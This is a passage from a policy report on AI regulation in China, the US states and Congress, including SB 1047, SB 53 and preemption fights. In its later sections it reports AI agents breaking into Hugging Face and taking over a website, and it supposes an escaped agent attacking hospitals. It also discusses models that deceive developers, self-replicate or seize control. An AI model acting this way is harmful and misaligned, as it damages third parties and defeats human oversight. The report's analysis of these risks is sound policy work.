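- five concern commercial wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets
- seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- two concern accuracy and reliability in services such as medical advice.

The company must write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 285 of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse.

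A company could easily pass that second test with a model that refused to discuss politics. The standard therefore also requires a bank of questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of them. So a chatbot has to discuss Chinese politics in an acceptable way, which is harder to engineer than refusing to discuss it.

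### Weapons and loss of control

Zou and Zhang, two legal scholars, find that the interim measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content, and the standard has the same focus. A question about making explosives might fall under terrorism or violence, but none of its 31 risks is about a model's ability to help a novice through the difficult stages of making a pathogen, break into networks on its own or evade its developers.

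The pass mark also shows that the tests are meant mainly to catch rude or politically awkward answers. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That standard may be tolerable for such answers, but it would be far too lenient for instructions on weapons, where one complete answer could be enough to cause serious harm.

The 2024 standard advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

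In the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, TC260 warned that AI systems might one day acquire resources on their own, replicate themselves and try to seize control from people. The second version, of September 2025, expanded on loss of control and on the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also proposed grading risks on five levels and building in ways to halt a system in an emergency.

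On paper, the framework goes further than anything the United States and China have endorsed together since Bletchley, and it is good evidence that Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously. But it only makes recommendations, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, and a model can get a filing number without meeting it. The framework could still become important, because Chinese regulators often turn guidance into standards and then use those standards to decide what a vague legal duty requires. TC260's content tests entered the filing process this way, and regulators could add a weapons test to it without any new law.

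### Labels, higher fines and AI companions

The labelling measures of 2025 address the narrower problem of people mistaking AI-generated content for real content. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on synthetic content that might confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content's source. Social media platforms must check for hidden labels and warn users when they find one. Before listing an app, app stores must ask the developer whether it generates content with AI and check how it labels that content.

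A provider may supply a version without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months. The police could then trace a fake video to the person who ordered it, if that person used a service that follows the rules.

The Cybersecurity Law is a statute, so it ranks above all these measures. In October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended it to add its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no duty on developers.

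The amended penalties probably matter more to companies. A network operator can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if it neglects its security duties and the results are especially serious, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. That is ten times the previous maximum, but close to California's limit for a single violation and far below the EU's. Chinese regulators' power to suspend a company's business or revoke its licence is a stronger threat.

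The newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. The CAC published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to carry out a security assessment before launching humanlike features, and again when they reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Providers also had to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, have a human take over a conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion.

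These rules place real duties on AI companies, with a check before release, and few Western governments have anything comparable. But they protect users from dependence and manipulation, and would not delay a model because it could attack a power grid.

### The comprehensive law that disappeared

For two years China seemed likely to go further. In June 2023 the State Council, the country's cabinet, listed an AI law in its annual legislative plan as a bill it was preparing to submit to the Standing Committee. The 2024 plan listed it again. Scholars published their own drafts to influence the law. A group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a "negative list" of risky AI products and services, which developers could work on only with a government permit. This would have been a true licensing system, and it could have covered development as well as release.

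The State Council's May 2025 plan no longer mentioned an AI law and referred only to advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI. Only a few weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had told the Communist Party's Politburo to speed up work on AI laws and to build systems for risk warning and emergency response.

The government has not explained the change. The most likely reason is that it did not want to write broad duties into law while the technology was changing quickly and Chinese companies were catching up with American ones. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Narrow measures also suit the CAC, which can write them in months and revise them without going through the legislature.

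Instead of a comprehensive AI law, China relied on a single article in the Cybersecurity Law, the labelling and companion rules, and a growing set of technical standards. Britain did not pass its promised bill either, but unlike Britain, China already had a compulsory check on AI services offered to the public.

### How steady has China been?

From 2023 to 2026, China's AI policy was mostly steadier than that of the US or the EU. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a day and the EU postponed its high-risk duties, while China kept adding rules. Its interim measures are still in force after more than three years, the number of filed services keeps rising, and the legislature has raised the fines.

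China also appears to enforce its rules. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and within about two months it reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing some 960,000 pieces of illegal content. Its targets included face-swapping tools, missing labels and services that had not filed.

Evidence of weaker political will in China is harder to see because the government has mostly loosened its rules before they took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) weakened its 2023 draft rules on generative AI within three months, after companies and academics objected. The proposed AI law never reached a vote. Western observers would probably call these events a retreat if they happened in London or Brussels.

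Support for industry has grown at the same time. In August 2025 the State Council launched its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent of the relevant market to use AI devices and agents by 2027. Officials who have to meet such a target have a reason to approve services quickly. The increase in filings from 302 to more than 700 in a year may therefore reflect diligent supervision, or approval that has become routine.

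Open-weight models are a larger gap in the rules. Many Chinese developers release them, and Beijing has used open AI to court other countries, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). When officials test a chatbot for filing, they test the service, including keyword filters and other safeguards on the company's computers. A person who downloads the weights gets the model without those safeguards and can retrain it. Someone in Brazil who does this is not using a service offered to the public in China, so the filing duty does not apply.

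China's willingness to regulate technology companies has shifted before. In late 2020 the authorities began a severe campaign against the largest ones, stopping the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group and fining Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. By the summer of 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) softened its draft rules on generative AI, the authorities were declaring most of the problems solved and courting the same companies to help revive the economy.

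China's AI rules have lasted because they serve an aim the Communist Party has held for decades, control of public information, and because the party has stayed in power. Their legal form does not explain their survival, since most are departmental measures, which the agencies could withdraw about as easily as a US president revokes an executive order. The party's aim and its hold on power suggest that the content rules will survive. They are much weaker evidence about a future rule on biological weapons or loss of control, which would have to compete with economic growth and the race against the United States.

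Outsiders see little of how China enforces its AI rules. The CAC publishes the names of the services it accepts, but not the test results, how many applications it rejects or what it asks companies to change. Its figures for enforcement campaigns combine trivial cases with serious ones. A regulator may have quietly told a developer to delay a model because of its cyber capabilities, or this may never have happened, and nobody abroad would know. The public evidence is therefore too limited to say confidently that China has no frontier safety regulation, or that its regulation is an example for other countries.

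### Talks with the United States

Neither China nor the United States can use its own rules to stop an AI release in the other country, so each government has some reason to talk to the other. In September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first held as part of the trade talks, but officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

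Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), mentions only a "dialogue on artificial intelligence" about risks and benefits.

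China and the United States differ over the purpose of their AI talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" for global governance and said the United Nations should have the central role. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side, spoke instead of specific threats, such as agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

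The incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from a Chinese company escaped during a test and began attacking American hospitals. A prompt message from Beijing might persuade Washington that this was an accident and help it to stop the agent. But the White House text does not say when the channel will open, which incidents justify using it, or what each side must tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The channel would also work only if Beijing knew about the escape. Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so officials might hear quickly from a victim in China. If all the victims were abroad, officials would depend on the developer to tell them.

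On 10 November Bessent set out a more ambitious agenda, in which he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to addressing deployment. An opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared testing methods would help with that, but neither government has offered to hold back a model that fails the tests.

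Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, over China's objections.

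Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their official accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions, but it will be easier to deny because no written statement records it.

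The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have confirmed that it took place. Beijing had announced a full round of talks for November. The White House had promised only a further exchange by November, and could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange.

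## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

The United States went into its talks with China with binding state rules for frontier developers but no federal one. In February 2024, while Biden's executive order was still in force, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that went much further than the order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a milder law. These laws require companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. None of the three appears to let an official hold back a model, which SB 1047 would have made possible.

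### SB 1047 and the power to stop a release

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and publish a version of the protocol without trade secrets. It would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer, not the state, would have controlled the shutdown, and would have had to say in advance when it would use it.

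Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction against a developer that broke these rules.

Biden's order would have let a company release a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, as long as the company reported its test results. If the model's filters often failed, SB 1047 would probably have made that release illegal, and a judge could have blocked it. But the Attorney General might have learned of the problem too late to seek that, since the company could file its signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after release, so the bill's protection for whistleblowers would have been very important.

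Both houses passed the bill by about three to one in August 2024. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, criticised it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Eight of California's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

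Most of the industry, including OpenAI, also opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A Meta executive told lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The complaint about open models had substance because the ban on unreasonable risk extended to modified copies. A company that published its weights would have had to consider what others might do after removing the safeguards. Supporters of the bill could reply that this risk is the danger of publishing the weights of a very capable model.

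Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a system's most basic functions, regardless of where people used the system. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if it rested on evidence. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing under an executive order, which Trump revoked less than four months later.

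Newsom's objection to SB 1047's focus on size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later. SB 53, now California's frontier AI act, uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sells little is exempt from most of the law. Its requirements also don't depend on where people use a system. The two bills differ much more in what they require of developers, and that probably mattered more to Newsom than the threshold did.

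### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the reasoning. A government risks locking in rules that don't work if it acts early and leaving people unprotected if it waits, so the first law should produce evidence by having companies design and disclose their own precautions and public bodies check their claims.

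Wiener turned these recommendations into SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists the changes lawmakers made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

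Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he said California could shape policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Published before training, specific enough for outsiders to check | Published by large developers, who choose their own standards |
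| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; the plan describes the company's use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that cause harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
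| Legal action | Penalties, damages and injunctions | Penalties only |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
| New state body | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |

The biggest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 is the release ban combined with the injunction. Together they would have required a judge to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a decision SB 53 leaves to the company. SB 53 also drops a substantial form of liability, the Attorney General's power to seek damages from a developer, including punitive damages. People can still sue under ordinary law, but SB 53 gives them no new claim when a model injures them.

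SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. For a training run that used $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it can penalize a company simply for failing to publish its plan, while SB 1047's large penalties would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

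SB 53 can make it unlawful to release a dangerous model, but only if the company's own plan forbids the release. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its plan. If the plan promises to hold back any model above a certain risk, releasing such a model is illegal. But the company may rewrite the plan to lower its standard, release the model the next day, and take up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Attorney General would have no obvious case, though journalists and employees would notice, and the embarrassment might hurt a large company.

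SB 53 gives the state some evidence that SB 1047 would not have provided. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries could be valuable because a dangerous model may first cause harm inside the company that built it. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and the law gives it no power to inspect a model or order a test.

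Describing SB 53 as "trust but verify" overstates how much the state can verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their plans, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The same paper quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful and regard the law as a first step, but they also want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

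### New York, Illinois and the business of auditing

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. That version resembled SB 1047. It barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, which removed the deployment ban.

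New York's law kept two advantages over California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Because overseeing frontier developers is the office's only job, it may come to understand their plans better than California's emergency office, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes.

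Hochul had a respectable reason to copy California, besides pressure from the industry. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, suggested that coordinating the two laws could strengthen them against federal preemption. Companies' main complaint is having to follow fifty different sets of rules, which is a weaker argument when the rules are nearly the same. But by copying California, New York gave up the one provision that could have stopped a model's release.

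Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which California had twice proposed and then dropped. Officials will learn from the audits whether what a company reports about itself is true, which addresses the weakness that ARI found in SB 53. But audits happen only once a year, and developers now replace their best models every few months, so a company could release a model, discover a problem and withdraw it between audits.

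| Law or bill | Thresholds and main terms | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; penalty up to 10 percent of that cost, or 30 percent for a repeat | Audits and penalties would have begun on 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with main duties above $500 million in revenue; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
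| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; up to $10 million, then $30 million | Rewritten before it took effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue; up to $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits of frontier developers by independent third parties | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |

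These thresholds cover very few models. When California passed SB 53, outside analysts thought only a handful exceeded 10^26 operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws.

Two more California bills concern who certifies and audits AI systems. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI systems. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules for their conduct and a way for the public to report misconduct.

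Certification could give companies a reason to accept outside scrutiny, but the companies would choose and pay their certifiers, who might compete by being lenient. A register of auditors would help with this. As drafted in 2025, neither bill would have stopped a company from releasing a model that failed certification or an audit.

### What happened when the law met an incident

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, so it provides the only evidence about enforcement. The Attorney General appears to have announced no penalties under it by the start of December 2026.

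The law faced an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, which had graded companies' Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the plan required those safeguards only if a model combined strong cyber capabilities with the ability to work independently for long periods. Such a dispute was predictable because companies write the rules they are accused of breaking and can say what they meant.

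The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was a much more serious test, and the law did not apply. Pho reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. An incident counts in any of these cases:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
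- a catastrophic risk comes true, which requires harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The agents broke into another company's computers but injured no one, so the incident met none of the first three conditions. There is a stronger case that it met the fourth, but the attack began during a test of cyber capabilities, and a developer could argue that such a test elicits this kind of behaviour.

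SB 1047 would probably have required incident reports within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. He has a strong case on incident reporting, although part of the gap between the two bills comes from changes lawmakers made to SB 53 in September 2025.

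Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures about systems from Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which OpenAI agents took over a German website. Companies may have told the state about some of these cases voluntarily, but the public would not know because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest.

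Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition that failed in July is not among them, so the Legislature would have to change it on its own initiative.

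### Why companies changed their minds

Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. The company said it would prefer a federal law, but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for agreement in Washington. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless lawmakers made further changes.

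OpenAI also resisted SB 53, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. The final law allows a small part of this. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's.

A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting around internal security controls. The company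 suggested that, without a federal law, the states were laying the foundation for a national standard.

The incidents are one reason for this change, but the laws had also become easier to accept. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law required them to continue and their rivals to do the same. A company that has just had a public failure will also have to pay for better monitoring regardless of the law, and may prefer that its competitors pay too.

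OpenAI's proposal would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and the company deserves credit for proposing a duty that would have applied to its own conduct. As reported, the proposal did not call for California to restore independent audits or the power to block a release.

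## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois can enforce their frontier AI laws only as long as Congress does not override them. Between May 2025 and July 2026, supporters of a single national policy made five attempts to override state AI laws or weaken them by other means. None had overridden the three frontier laws by the start of December 2026. The first proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules and replaced them with almost nothing, while the latest would let the federal government suspend a frontier model.

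### Why preemption needs Congress

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can expressly preempt state law by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts can also find that federal law implicitly preempts a state law, for example when a company cannot obey both. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law, and Congress has passed no general AI safety law. An agency can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given it, and a president cannot enlarge those powers by executive order.

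A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and California wants to require reports within 24. California can impose the shorter deadline if the federal rule is a floor, but has to accept 72 hours if it is a ceiling.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending changes. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems, with some exceptions, such as laws that treat AI like any other technology. It would have covered laws on frontier safety, deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots for children. The House passed the package by one vote.

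A budget bill was attractive because it can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of the 100 votes. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have no real effect on federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws has none. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. A state would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million for broadband. Opponents feared that the wording could also endanger money from BEAD, the existing $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

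The White House and much of the technology industry wanted the moratorium, while state officials from both parties opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exceptions for children's safety and artists' voices, then abandoned the deal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), she forced the 1 July 2025 vote in which the Senate removed the moratorium 99–1.

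The margin overstates opposition to the provision, since even Cruz, who wrote it, voted to remove it. After Blackburn withdrew her support, the remaining supporters expected to lose and had little reason to vote publicly for an unpopular measure. Still, the vote showed that they could not find a simple majority for blocking state rules without setting federal ones.

### The annual defence bill

Republican leaders tried again within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating preemption language. They hoped to attach it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year.

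Adding preemption to the defence bill was harder in one respect, because the bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promoted the idea, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. But supporters never published an agreed text, so other members could not tell which state laws they would give up or what they would get in return. Negotiators left preemption out of the final bill in December.

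### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Its "sole responsibility" is to fight state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force can argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states or conflicts with an existing federal rule.

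The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its broadband networks. It revived, in another form and without a vote, the link between AI laws and broadband money that the Senate had rejected in July.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right about the order's direct effect, since California's frontier law still took effect on schedule three weeks later. But the order makes state laws expensive to keep, because a state has to defend its law in court and may lose federal money while it waits for a ruling.

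Agencies have since tried to supply the missing federal law. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would declare a law like Colorado's AI Act "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, and a court can disagree. Broadband Breakfast reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, also opposed efforts by the Federal Communications Commission to preempt state AI laws.

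Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and medical care. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025 and Polis had doubts about it from the start.

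The administration also pressured state legislators directly. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and called the bill "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, which resembled California's law, had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

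The order and the pressure around it have had some effect in Colorado and Utah but have not changed what states are legally allowed to do. As of late November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory appears to have led to a court ruling on preemption.

### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework contained recommendations but no bill text. According to the Associated Press, the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". It also proposed that states should not penalise a developer when someone else uses its product unlawfully, or unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be legal without it.

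The framework left states more power than the moratorium would have. They could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They could also decide where companies may build data centres and set rules for their own use of AI. The framework also addressed concerns shared by voters in both parties, such as electricity prices and children's use of chatbots. Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist who now works at the Abundance Institute, called it "an attempt to build a larger tent".

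None of the framework's principles that AP lists concerns catastrophic risk, so the framework would have removed state rules on frontier safety without replacing them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said the framework lacked strong accountability for AI companies. House Republican leaders endorsed it, and Blackburn described it as a roadmap. The House leaders and the administration considered attaching preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*, but Congress had not enacted preemption by December.

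### Federal duties in return for preemption

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States would give up laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would face federal duties similar to those in California, New York and Illinois, with outside audits and higher penalties.

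Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the three states' frontier laws as "federalized" under the draft. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal version. The draft would preempt other state laws, including a California act that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. States could still regulate how people use AI.

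The federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. That made the trade fairly even and would have forced Congress to revisit the subject. But if Congress had not renewed them, the federal audits would have ended just as states regained the power to write their own rules.

The draft drew opposition from both parties. Leading House Democrats on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Unions and consumer groups also rejected the preemption clause, while two software industry associations supported the draft.

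Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. They introduced the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill differs from the draft on several important points, though people often describe it as if it had the same terms.

| | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
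| State rules displaced | Rules specifically on developing AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years unless renewed | No end date |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Three tiers, based on training compute, revenue and AI spending |
| Federal overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
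| Outside checks | Licensed auditors every six months | Annual audits for large developers; licensed assessors at least every six months for the largest |
| Ordinary penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| Power to suspend a model | None reported | Secretary of Commerce |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

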